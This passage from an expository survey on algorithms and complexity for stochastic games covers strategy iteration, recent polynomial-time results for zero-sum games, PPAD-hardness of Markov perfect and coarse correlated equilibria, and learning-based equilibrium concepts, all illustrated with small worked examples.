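In a turn-based game only one agent has a choice in each state, so each matrix game has a single row or column. That agent takes its best option, so both agents have optimal pure stationary strategies. If the poacher could see where the patrol had gone, it would always choose the other bay. The patrol must randomise only because the poacher chooses at the same time.

Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, describes an extension of policy iteration to these games, called strategy iteration. Agent 1 starts with any pure strategy, and solving an MDP gives agent 2's best reply to it. Agent 1 then switches to an action that raises its value against best replies, and repeats this until no switch helps.

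In *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial* (2013), Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick bounded the number of rounds. With n states and m actions in total, the bound is proportional to

m/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)).

Each round multiplies the gap to the optimal values by at most γ. After about 1/(1 − γ) · log(n/(1 − γ)) rounds, the loss from at least one poor action is so large relative to the remaining gap that no later strategy can use that action. Since there are m actions, this can happen at most m times. The resulting bound on the number of rounds is strongly polynomial for a fixed γ, but it grows as fast as the number of rounds of value iteration when γ approaches 1.

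Computer scientists had reason to expect a polynomial algorithm for turn-based games. A strategy for agent 1 can prove that the value of a state is at least some number, and anyone can check the proof by solving the MDP that the strategy leaves to agent 2. A strategy for agent 2 can prove in the same way that the value is at most some number. Polynomial algorithms are known for most problems with short proofs of both yes and no answers, but for decades nobody found one for turn-based games.

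Zwick's paper analyses a randomised algorithm whose guarantee does not depend on γ. The algorithm removes a random action that the current strategy does not use, solves the smaller game in the same way, and puts the action back. If the action would improve the result, it switches to that action and continues from there. If agent 1 controls n states with two actions each, the expected number of switches is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100, this is about 485 million, compared with about 10³⁰ pure strategies. The bound is called subexponential because its exponent is proportional to √n.

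In practice, strategy iteration usually finishes quickly. Asadi and colleagues offer an explanation for games whose transitions are not random. They prove that if a small random amount is added to every payoff, variants of strategy iteration take polynomial time on average, whatever the original payoffs were. This explanation does not extend to all turn-based games. They also cite a proof that when transitions are random, policy iteration can be slow despite such noise, even with only one agent.

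### Two quasipolynomial algorithms

In October 2026, researchers closed most of the gap between these bounds and a polynomial one. For n = 1,000, a quasipolynomial running time such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm finds the fixed point of any function that, like Shapley's operator, is a contraction in the max norm, which measures the distance between two lists by the largest difference in any entry. With one state, the problem is easy at any discount factor. In the patrol game, T raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.725, so the value must be above 0.5. Testing the midpoint of the remaining interval in each round halves the possible error.

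With more than one state, T can move an estimate away from its true value. Suppose state X gives no reward and leads to state Y, which gives a reward of 1 in every period for ever. With γ = 0.9 and totals multiplied by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1, the true values are 0.9 for X and 1 for Y. If both estimates are 0.5, T lowers the estimate for X to 0.45, although the true value is higher. T is certain to move an estimate in the right direction only for the state whose estimate is furthest from its true value (here Y, whose estimate rises to 0.55), and that state is not known in advance.

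Soleymani and Farina therefore keep a range for every state and shrink all the ranges together:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 for every state. Together the ranges form a cube that contains the fixed point.
2. Label each state "low" or "high". The label must be "low" if the true value lies in the lowest eighth of the range and "high" if it lies in the highest eighth. In between, either label will do.
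3. Cut off the highest eighth of the range for every state labelled "low" and the lowest eighth for every state labelled "high". The fixed point stays in the cube, whose sides are now 7/8 as long.
4. Repeat until the cube is small enough. Reaching a width of 0.001 takes 52 rounds, whatever the discount factor.

Most of the work goes into finding the labels. The algorithm divides the states into two halves, fixes the estimates of one half at the middle of their ranges, and solves the smaller problem for the other half in the same way. It then does the same with the halves exchanged. The combined answers give labels that are reliable only for values extremely close to the end of a range. The algorithm improves them by boosting, a technique from machine learning that combines many weak predictions by majority vote. Since each problem splits into problems half its size, d states need about log₂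 d levels of splitting, and the work multiplies at every level. The resulting bound on the running time is

(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^(C · log² d),

where ε is the permitted error and C is a constant.

Chen, Li and Yannakakis had shown that a polynomial number of evaluations of T is enough, but their method took exponential time to choose where to evaluate it. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates the values of Shapley's games, including those with simultaneous moves, in quasipolynomial time, and it solves turn-based games exactly.

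In the same month, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical papers produced by an unreleased model. The catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of turn-based game. One is for stochastic mean-payoff games, in which agents care about their long-run average payoff. According to Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number*, this algorithm finds the states whose value is at least 0 in time about L^(log L) for an input of length L.

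The result also covers discounted turn-based games. If play returns to the starting state s with probability 1 − γ after every stage, then between two returns agent 1 earns an average total of v(s) over an average of 1/(1 − γ) stages. Its long-run average payoff per stage is therefore (1 − γ) · v(s). Subtracting different constants from all payoffs and checking whether this average is still at least 0 gives v(s) to any accuracy. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI's algorithms exploit the structure of the games, while their own needs only a contraction. OpenAI's October result therefore does not cover games with simultaneous moves.

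### Polynomial algorithms at every discount factor

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. It can solve the program at the start of this section, and therefore every MDP, in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, however close γ is to 1. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists both this algorithm and a polynomial algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information (turn-based games).

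Lu and colleagues adapt a search procedure from OpenAI's linear programming paper to max-norm maps. They prove that it finds an approximate fixed point in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of digits of accuracy, even if the map is only non-expansive, meaning that it never increases distances. For contractions, the time is also polynomial in the number of digits of 1 − γ. A month earlier, Soleymani and Farina had called this a central open problem and explained that solving it would give polynomial-time approximation of Shapley's games. Together, the two papers therefore show that these simultaneous-move games can be approximated in polynomial time at every discount factor.

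The procedure tests a list of estimates and records whether T raises or lowers each one. It relies on the direction only for the entry that is furthest off. It chooses the next list to balance a pool of guesses, each of which proposes bounds on up to four entries of the fixed point, and it gives more weight to guesses that fit the results so far. The number of guesses is exponential in the number of digits wanted. The algorithm avoids listing them by grouping guesses that have done equally well and working with the size of each group.

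Approximate values lead to approximate equilibria. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true value and each agent plays an optimal strategy of the matrix games built from the estimates. Each agent's guaranteed payoff is then below the true value by at most 2γδ per stage, or 2γδ/(1 − γ) in total after discounting, so neither agent can gain more than 4γδ/(1 − γ) by changing its strategy. For example, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001 give a 0.036-approximate MPE. If γ is closer to 1, the estimates must be more accurate, but the number of extra digits needed is only about the number of digits in 1/(1 − γ).

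In turn-based games with rational data, the values are fractions whose denominators have a limited number of digits, so a close enough approximation determines them exactly. Dorfman and Zwick (2026) observe in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that optimal strategies then follow in linear time, since each agent can take any action that attains the value of its state. They prove that finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game if payoffs are long-run averages and transitions are deterministic.

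The new bounds are theoretical. In Lu and colleagues' proof, the number of estimates the procedure tests grows like d⁶⁰, where d is the number of states, so doubling d multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁸. For games of ordinary size with a moderate discount factor, value iteration and strategy iteration remain the practical methods.

Lu and colleagues also give a strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based discounted games without chance, for any γ. It keeps one pure strategy for each agent. Agent 1's strategy guarantees agent 1 at least L(s) from state s, and agent 2's strategy limits agent 1 to at most U(s), so the true value lies between L(s) and U(s). The method could cycle if both agents simply switched to best replies to each other. Instead, each round starts from the midpoints between L and U and solves a fixed-point problem for corrections to them, each limited to a quarter of the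 largest gap. An agent changes its action only where the corrected estimate improves on its old guarantee. The largest gap falls by at least half in every round.

Halving the gap repeatedly would never by itself bring it to 0. But in a game without chance, two pure strategies lead play along a path into a cycle, so the possible gaps are whole-number combinations of a short list of discounted payoffs. Lu and colleagues show that the sizes of all such combinations fall into a few limited ranges. A gap that halves in every round leaves each range quickly, so after polynomially many rounds it must be exactly 0. With k states where chance moves, the running time is N^(O(2ᵏ)), where N measures the size of the game. This is polynomial for fixed k, but each additional chance state can double the exponent.

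| Result | Games | Discount factor | Time | Simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2013) | Turn-based | Fixed | Strongly polynomial | No |
| Soleymani and Farina, October 2026 | All two-agent zero-sum | Any | Quasipolynomial | Yes, approximately |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Turn-based | Any, or long-run average | Quasipolynomial | No |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | One agent | Any | Strongly polynomial | Not applicable |
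| Lu and colleagues, policy improvement | Turn-based without chance | Any | Strongly polynomial | No |
| Lu and colleagues, fixed-point search | All two-agent zero-sum | Any | Polynomial | Yes, approximately |

### Simultaneous moves without discounting

The same methods do not settle zero-sum games in which the agents move simultaneously and care about their long-run average payoff. The value of such a game is the limit of its discounted values as γ approaches 1, so one could try to solve a discounted game with γ close enough to 1. But the known bounds require 1 − γ to be doubly exponentially small, as Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Writing down such a γ takes exponentially many digits, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits still takes exponential time.

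Asadi and Chatterjee prove that an approximate value of these games always has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. They also show that deciding whether the exact value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether an integer is positive when the integer is given only as a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Repeated squaring can make such an integer exponentially long, and no polynomial-time method for finding its sign is known.

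## How hard general-sum equilibria are to compute

The fast methods for zero-sum games search for a single list of values, because all equilibria of such a game have the same values. Equilibria of a general-sum game can have different values. In the harvest example, the values from Good range from 10 to 20 across the seven MPE. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds even an approximate MPE in every general-sum game. The problem is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD, which is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists.

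### The End of the Line problem

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 as a class of search problems that always have a solution. The model problem is End of the Line. It concerns a directed graph with 2^k nodes, each named by a string of k binary digits. Every node has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The node 00…0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other node that is the first or last on a path.

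With k = 3, the arrows might be 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 010 → 111, with 001 and 100 isolated. The solutions are 110, 010 and 111. A solution always exists because the path from 00…0 must end. There are finitely many nodes, and the path cannot return to one it has visited, since that node would need a second arrow in, or 00…0 would need a first.

The input describes the graph with two short programs instead of listing its arrows. One program computes the next node and the other computes the previous node. With k = 100, the programs may fit on a page, while the graph has about 10³⁰ nodes. Following the path always works but may take about 10³⁰ steps, and no known method is always much faster.

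A search problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time translation turns it into End of the Line and turns the solutions back into solutions of the original problem. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it in this way, and PPAD-complete if both are true. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD.

### One state is enough for hardness

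If a stochastic game has one state, the agents' actions cannot change the next state, so an MPE is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-agent matrix game is PPAD-complete, so finding an MPE of a stochastic game is at least as hard.

The problem remains hard even if small errors are allowed. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) restates the known result that the matrix problem is PPAD-complete even if each agent may gain up to 1/r by deviating, where r is a certain polynomial in the size of the game. Unless PPAD-complete problems have polynomial algorithms, every polynomial-time algorithm fails at this accuracy on infinitely many games. Matrix games with payoffs between 0 and 1 are easier for a fixed error such as 0.01, for which Lipton, Markakis and Mehta gave a quasipolynomial algorithm in 2003.

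Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate MPE is in PPAD even when the game has many states, so the problem is PPAD-complete. Converting the stochastic game into a matrix game doesn't prove this, because the matrix has exponentially many rows and its equilibria need not be Markov perfect.

### A short program for the fixed-point map

Their proof starts from the map f of the existence proof, which shifts probability towards actions that would bring a one-step gain. Applying f does not require listing the A^S pure strategies. In the harvest example, it involves eight probabilities and two systems of two linear equations.

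Deng and colleagues used Brouwer's theorem because existence proofs that rely on Kakutani's theorem, like Fink's, do not in general show that a problem is in PPAD. Besides a short program for the function f, the proof needs a limit on how fast f can change, so that a grid of profiles can represent it, and a guarantee that an approximate fixed point is an approximate equilibrium.

The limit on the rate of change is a Lipschitz constant λ. If two profiles differ by at most δ in every probability, f sends them to profiles that differ by at most λδ. Deng and colleagues prove this for

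λ = 11 n S² A² R / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of agents and R the largest payoff. The bound follows the change through each step of the calculation. For the harvest example, with n = S = A = 2, R = 3 and γ = 0.9, the steps are:

| Quantity | Largest change |
|---|---|
| An agent's value in a state | 9,600δ |
| The one-step payoff of an action | 14,400δ |
| The gain from an action | 24,000δ |
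| A probability after applying f | 72,001δ |

The last line adds the original change δ, the change in the action's own gain and the change in the sum of both actions' gains. The general formula rounds this up to 105,600. The 2021 version by Deng and colleagues used 9 instead of 11, which gives 86,400. Both constants cover the worst case. When the agents restrain with the same probability in both states, raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the output of f from 0.392 to 0.806, an increase only 1.4 times as large as the increase in the probability.

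### From an approximate fixed point to an approximate equilibrium

Suppose both agents in the harvest example restrain with probability 0.99 in both states. Restraining is better than taking by about 0.764, so an agent would gain 0.01 · 0.764, or about 0.0076, by restraining with probability 1. But f changes the probabilities by only 0.000076, so the profile is much closer to being a fixed point of f than to being an equilibrium.

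In general, let an agent use a worse action with a small probability t, and let Δ be the difference between the better and the worse action. The gain from dropping the worse action is tΔ, while f lowers its probability by only about t²Δ. If f moves the profile by ε, the gain can therefore be as large as √(εΔ). Deng and colleagues prove that it is never much worse than this. If f moves no probability by more than ε, no one-step gain exceeds

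A · (R√ε′ + √ε′/(1 − γ) + ε′), where ε′ = ε · (1 + AR/(1 − γ)).

As shown earlier, the total gain from any change of strategy is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times this bound.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, could not verify a step in the 2021 version of the square-root argument. That version measured the gain from changing an action at every visit to a state. The 2022 version uses one-step gains instead, so the agent's value is exactly the average of the one-step payoffs, as the argument requires.

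Jin and colleagues also gave two proofs of their own, for discount factors and errors that are not too extreme. One uses the same one-step map. The other uses a property they call pseudo-linearity, which means that if an agent changes its strategy in only one state, its value moves in one direction, at a rate that differs from that of a straight line by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ).

For example, suppose agent 2 restrains in Good and takes in Bad, while agent 1 takes in Bad and restrains in Good with probability x. Starting from Good, agent 1 earns (12 − 10x)/(1 − 0.9x), which rises from 12 at x = 0 to 20 at x = 1 but is only 12.7 at x = ½. If agent 1 changes its behaviour in both states at once, its value can fall and then rise. It earns 12 if it always takes and 20 if it always restrains, but only 8.64 if it restrains with probability ½ in both states.

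### A path through a grid of profiles

The last part of the proof turns the search for an approximate fixed point into End of the Line. In the harvest example, if both agents use the same strategy, a profile is a point in a square, with the probability p of restraint in Good on one axis and the probability q of restraint in Bad on the other. Put a fine grid on the square and label every grid point:

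- 1 if p is positive and f does not raise p
- 2 if the point does not have label 1, q is positive and f does not raise q
- 0 otherwise

We can cut the square into small triangles with grid points as corners. Suppose the corners of a triangle have all three labels between them. Then f lowers neither probability at the corner labelled 0, does not raise p at the corner labelled 1, and does not raise q at the corner labelled 2. These corners are one grid step apart and f cannot change fast, so f barely moves the corner labelled 0.

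One can find such a triangle by walking through doors, which are edges with one end labelled 0 and the other labelled 1. A triangle with labels 0, 1 and 2 has exactly one door, and every other triangle has two or none. A walk that enters a triangle through a door can therefore leave through a second one unless the triangle has all three labels. Keeping the label 0 on the left when crossing a door gives every step a direction, so the triangles form a graph like the one in End of the Line. A short program computes the next triangle from the labels at the current triangle's corners.

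The boundary has three doors, all on the bottom edge, where q = 0, next to the equilibria with p = 0, p = √5/3 and p = 1. Adding a row of points below that edge, with label 0 on the first point and 1 on the others, leaves only one door on the boundary. The extra row adds no false solutions, because no point in that strip has label 2.

In this example the path ends almost at once, at "always take", because the corner p = q = 0 has label 0 and its neighbours have labels 1 and 2. In other games the path may wind through much of the grid. With more agents, states or actions, the space of profiles has more dimensions, and simplices with more corners replace the triangles.

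### The size of the grid

The error bounds determine how fine the grid must be. Suppose we want a 0.1-approximate MPE of the harvest example, with all four probabilities free to vary:

1. A total gain of at most 0.1 requires a one-step gain of at most 0.1 · (1 − γ) = 0.01.
2. By the square-root bound, f may then move no probability by more than about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.
3. With λ = 105,600, the grid step must be about 105,601 times smaller again, which means about 4 × 10¹³ divisions for each probability.

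Deng and colleagues' 2021 formula for the grid is more conservative and gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ divisions. Even the coarser grid has about 4 × 10⁵⁴ points, which would take a computer about 10³⁸ years to visit at a billion points per second. By comparison, solving the equations for each of the 81 combinations of supports finds all seven equilibria exactly.

The grid is still small enough for the proof, because membership in PPAD depends on the length of a node's name, not on the number of nodes. Four numbers below 4 × 10¹³ take only 184 binary digits. The number of digits grows only with the logarithms of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε, so the result holds for discount factors very close to 1 and exponentially small errors. Membership in PPAD therefore limits how hard the problem can be, but does not give a practical method.

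### Why the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard

Computing an approximate MPE is probably not NP-hard, because every game has an MPE. NP-hardness comes from questions whose answer may be no, such as whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Suppose a polynomial-time translation turned every formula into a game, and we could quickly tell from any approximate MPE of that game whether the formula was satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, the approximate MPE would then be a short proof that anyone could check quickly. Every "no" answer in NP would have such a proof, so NP would equal co-NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

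PPAD-hardness is thus weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P equals NP, PPAD-complete problems have polynomial algorithms too, but the converse is unknown.

Finding a good equilibrium is a different problem from finding any equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix game has an equilibrium in which every agent gets at least a given payoff. The same is true of stochastic games with one state. An algorithm that finds some MPE could return "always take" in the harvest example, and deciding whether a game has a better MPE may be harder than finding one.

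### General-sum games in which agents take turns

The hardness proof for one-state games does not work for turn-based games, because only one agent has a choice in the single state and it can pick its best action. Backward induction also solves turn-based games with a fixed last stage. The agent that controls each state in the last stage takes its best action there, then the agent that controls each state one stage earlier takes its best action given those choices, and so on back to the first stage.

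The same method gives an approximate equilibrium of an endless turn-based game if strategies may depend on the stage number. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs between 0 and 3, everything after stage 55 is worth less than 0.1 to any agent. So we can solve the first 55 stages backwards and let the agents do anything afterwards, and no agent can gain more than 0.1 by deviating.

Jin and colleagues proved that finding a stationary equilibrium of a turn-based game is PPAD-hard for any fixed discount factor of at least ½. A plan computed for a fixed number of stages need not be stationary, since an agent may act differently in the same state at different stages. In some turn-based games, every stationary equilibrium requires an agent to randomise.

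Their proof builds a game that simulates a generalised circuit, a network of gates that compute numbers between 0 and 1. Outputs may feed back into earlier gates, so finding numbers that fit every gate is a fixed-point problem. This problem is PPAD-hard even if each gate is allowed a small constant error. In the game, each agent controls one state, and its probability of playing the first of its actions represents a number.

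For example, a gate that copies a number uses three agents: *in*, *out* and an auxiliary agent. The auxiliary agent can move to *in*'s state or towards *out*'s state, and prefers the state whose controller is more likely to play its first action. *Out*'s payoffs lead it to raise its probability of playing its first action if the auxiliary agent prefers *in*'s state, and to lower it if the auxiliary agent prefers *out*'s. Neither situation can persist in equilibrium, so *out*'s probability must approximately equal *in*'s.

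Every agent's value depends on the whole game, so one gate could disturb another. Jin and colleagues prevent this by inserting long chains of states without payoffs, so that discounting makes distant effects negligible.

Their construction has as many agents as states, and each agent receives payoffs in at most four states. They also identified easier cases. A polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of a turn-based game with a fixed number of states. Another does so when each agent controls a single state and receives payoffs only there, and all the payoffs have the same sign. In that case a pure equilibrium always exists, and the agents reach an approximate equilibrium by taking turns switching to better replies. If the transitions are also deterministic, an algorithm based on the graph of states finds an exact equilibrium.

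*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that the problem is still hard with two agents, a question Jin and colleagues had left open. With only two agents, each must control many gates, and the payoffs that make an agent behave correctly at one gate can conflict with those at another. Daskalakis and colleagues rewrite the circuit to avoid these conflicts.

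The PPAD-hardness result holds for a discount factor of ½ and a constant permitted error. Two-agent matrix games can be solved to any constant error in quasipolynomial time, so that problem is not PPAD-hard unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in quasipolynomial time. In a stochastic game, each state can hold part of a gate of the circuit being encoded, and each agent's strategy in an approximate MPE must be nearly optimal from every state. The error allowed at each gate therefore does not shrink as the circuit grows.

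### Coarse correlated equilibria

In a matrix game, the difficulty comes from requiring the agents to randomise independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) drops this requirement. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent its part. Before hearing its part, an agent may decide to ignore the mediator and play a fixed action instead. The distribution is a CCE if no agent gains on average by doing so.

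In the boats' game, each boat earns 1 if both choose the same bank. The mediator could toss a coin and send both boats north or both south, so that each earns 1. A boat earns ½ on average if it ignores the mediator, or if the two boats toss separate coins.

The conditions for a CCE are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions. For two agents with A actions each, a linear program with A² variables and 2A such conditions finds one in polynomial time. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so a CCE always exists.

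A stationary CCE of a stochastic game has one distribution over joint actions for each state, and the mediator draws from it afresh at every visit. In a perfect CCE, no agent can gain from any state by switching strategies while the others keep playing their parts. In the weaker, non-perfect version, no agent can gain this way on average over a given distribution of starting states.

Daskalakis and colleagues show that neither version is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, even with two agents who take turns. In a turn-based game only one agent's action matters in each state, so replacing the mediator's joint distribution with independent draws leaves all values the same and turns any CCE into a Nash equilibrium. The hardness of turn-based games therefore carries over to CCEs. Since every MPE is a perfect CCE, finding an approximate CCE is also in PPAD.

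The hardness proof for the weaker version needed an extra assumption for constant errors. When play starts in one of S states chosen uniformly at random, an agent can act badly from a few of them and still have a small average loss, so the gates in those states may fail. Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for an error proportional to 1/S, which is too small to let an agent act badly from even one state. For a constant error, they relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, that it is PPAD-hard even to satisfy most of the gates in a circuit.

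OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, a preprint of 25 September 2026. The proof would make the result for constant errors unconditional. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites the preprint. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the announcement but still assumes the conjecture in its own results.

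### Plans that depend on the stage

Correlation does make equilibria easier to compute if the mediator's distribution may change from stage to stage. Backward induction then requires one linear program for each state at each stage. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs up to 3, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 55 stages, or 110 linear programs for a game with two states.

The following table shows how hard it is to find approximate equilibria. The last column assumes that 1/(1 − γ) is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

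| Equilibrium | One state | Stationary, many states | Stage-dependent, many states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Nash, turn-based | Trivial | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |
| CCE, simultaneous moves | Polynomial | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |

Agents can also learn a stage-dependent CCE without knowing the payoffs or transitions in advance. Earlier algorithms either needed a number of trial runs exponential in the number of agents or produced plans that depended on more than the state and the stage.

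Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm avoids both problems. It stores plans that reach the states found so far and uses them to return there. Working backwards from the last stage, each agent adjusts its action probabilities in those states with a standard method for learning from its own payoffs alone. The algorithm assigns the highest possible payoff to rarely visited states, so the agents have a reason to explore them. It stops when the new plan reaches no further states with significant probability.

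The number of runs grows in proportion to

S³ · A / ((1 − γ)¹⁰ ε³),

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. With twenty boats this factor is 2, whereas the number of joint actions is 1,048,576. The bound is polynomial but large. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1 on the scale of a single stage, it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ runs even without the logarithmic factors. The algorithm guarantees only the non-perfect kind of equilibrium, because the agents cannot learn how to act in states that they almost never reach.

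### One agent controls the transitions

The hardness proofs for CCE depended on games in which correlation has no effect. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, asked whether the problem is also hard in single-controller games, where correlation can matter. In these games all agents may affect the payoffs, but only one agent's actions affect the next state. An example is a fishery where a large trawler and a small boat compete for the same fish, but only the trawler's catch is big enough to change the stock.

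Farina and colleagues proved in July 2026 that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-complete for these games too. This holds even with two agents, two actions each and a constant error, for any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16. Their result for the non-perfect version assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, an assumption that OpenAI's announced proof would also remove.

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem in which every variable is 0, 1 or undetermined. Each variable becomes a state. The agent that doesn't control the transitions earns 1 when its action matches the controller's, so it has to copy any action the controller takes with near certainty. The controller's payoff in that state depends mainly on the other agent's action, so the controller chooses its own action by where it leads. States that play never leaves have fixed payoffs, chosen so that the controller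 prefers the action that the circuit's gate requires. The CCE therefore gives a solution of the circuit even if the agents' actions are strongly correlated. Farina and colleagues give an example in which the resulting CCE is not close to any Nash equilibrium.

Either of two changes makes the single-controller problem easy. If only the other agents affect the payoffs, they can compute a CCE separately in each state, and the controller then solves an ordinary MDP. The problem is also easy if the mediator may draw a pure stationary strategy for every agent once, before play. Because only the controller's strategy determines the discounted occupancies, the controller's payoff is linear in the occupancies it chooses, and each other agent's payoff is linear in its own action probabilities. Simple learning methods find a CCE of this kind efficiently.

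A single draw correlates an agent's actions across states and visits, as in mixed strategies. The problem is PPAD-hard with a stationary mediator, which draws independently at each visit.

### An equilibrium that learning agents approach

Since a stationary CCE is hard to find, we cannot expect simple learning algorithms to reach one in every game. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) describes what two standard kinds of learning algorithm reach instead, which it calls a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (MBCCE).

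An MBCCE is a distribution over pairs of a stationary profile and a state. A mediator draws a profile, then draws a state according to how often play under that profile visits it. The agents see the state but not the profile. Before hearing its recommended action, an agent may choose to play a fixed action in the current stage instead. Everyone follows the drawn profile from the next stage on. In an MBCCE, no agent gains by deviating this way in any state that can occur.

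If the game has one state, an MBCCE is an ordinary CCE. If the distribution puts all its weight on one profile and every state can occur, that profile is an MPE.

In D'Andrea and Light's example, each of two agents can invest at a cost of ½. In the good state each agent earns 1, less any investment, and the next state is good with probability ¾. In the bad state nobody earns anything, and the next state is good with probability one third for each agent that invests. The discount factor is 0.8.

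Neither agent invests in the good state. In the bad state, an agent wants to invest exactly when the other invests with probability below ½. The game therefore has three MPE, in which the probabilities of investing in the bad state are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). No other pair of probabilities is possible in a stationary CCE.

An MBCCE allows many more. For instance, the mediator can choose between the profiles (⅔, 0) and (0, ⅔) with equal probability. If agent 1 instead invests with certainty at the current stage, its expected total rises by about 0.038 under (⅔, 0) and falls by the same amount under (0, ⅔). The agent does not know which profile the mediator chose, so it gains nothing on average.

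The condition rules out only gains from a change at one stage. If agent 1 invests every time play is in the bad state, its expected total from that state rises from 0.962 to 0.974. The one-step test does not rule this out here, because one draw of a profile governs the whole of play. The test holds fixed how often each profile leads to the bad state, but an agent that changes its behaviour also changes that frequency. An MBCCE is therefore a weaker condition than an MPE or a stationary CCE.

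D'Andrea and Light prove that two algorithms approach the set of MBCCE, though the agents' strategies need not converge. In the first, the agents learn from one continuous run of play and estimate the value of their current joint behaviour as they go. Its proof assumes that play can get from any state to any other when all agents choose their actions uniformly at random. In the second, which works in every finite discounted game, the agents play separate episodes and adjust their action probabilities after each. Its average error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes.

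In some large games the result also yields a stationary CCE. Suppose the next state depends only on an average of all agents' actions, as in a fishery with many similar boats, so that no single boat has much influence on the stock. Averaging the joint actions that the algorithms produce in each state then gives an approximate stationary CCE, with an error of order 1/n for n boats. This is consistent with the hardness results, which use games where a single agent can determine the next state.

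## Algorithms for general-sum games in use

PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result, and economists and computer scientists still compute MPE of particular general-sum games. Their methods search over behavioural strategies and values instead of the many pure strategies. Most have no useful bound on their running time, and some can fail to find an equilibrium.

### Why value iteration fails

Value iteration relies on the one-shot game in each state having a single value. General-sum games lack this property, as *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes, so a program needs a rule for choosing among the equilibria of each state's game.

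Suppose the rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the harvest example. If the starting estimates are 1.2 for Good and 0 for Bad, each agent gets 2 + 0.9 · 1.2 = 3.08 in Good when both restrain, while a lone taker gets 3, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Repeated rounds lead to the values of "always restrain", 20 in Good and 18 in Bad. If the starting estimates are instead 1 for Good and 0 for Bad, mutual restraint gives each agent only 2.9, less than the 3 from taking alone, so both agents take and the estimates approach 10 in both states. A difference of 0.2 in one starting estimate therefore leads to a difference of 10 in the limit for Good, whereas a contraction would have brought the estimates together. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) gives this lack of contraction as the reason algorithms for zero-sum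 games fail to reach an MPE in general-sum games.

Value iteration still contracts in a few games with more than two agents. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) studies games in which agents interact in pairs and all payoffs sum to zero. Value iteration contracts in these games if the network of interactions is a star, with one central agent who interacts with each of the others. For other networks, finding a stationary equilibrium is computationally intractable.

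### When action values hide the equilibrium

Value iteration at least converges in the harvest example. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, gives a turn-based game in which it does not. Agent 1 acts in state 1 and agent 2 acts in state 2. Each can keep the move or pass it to the other, and the discount factor is ¾.

| State | Who acts | Action | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 | Next state |
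|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Agent 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pure stationary profile is an equilibrium. If agent 1 sends, agent 2 prefers to send. Agent 1 then prefers to keep, so agent 2 prefers to keep, and agent 1 prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12.

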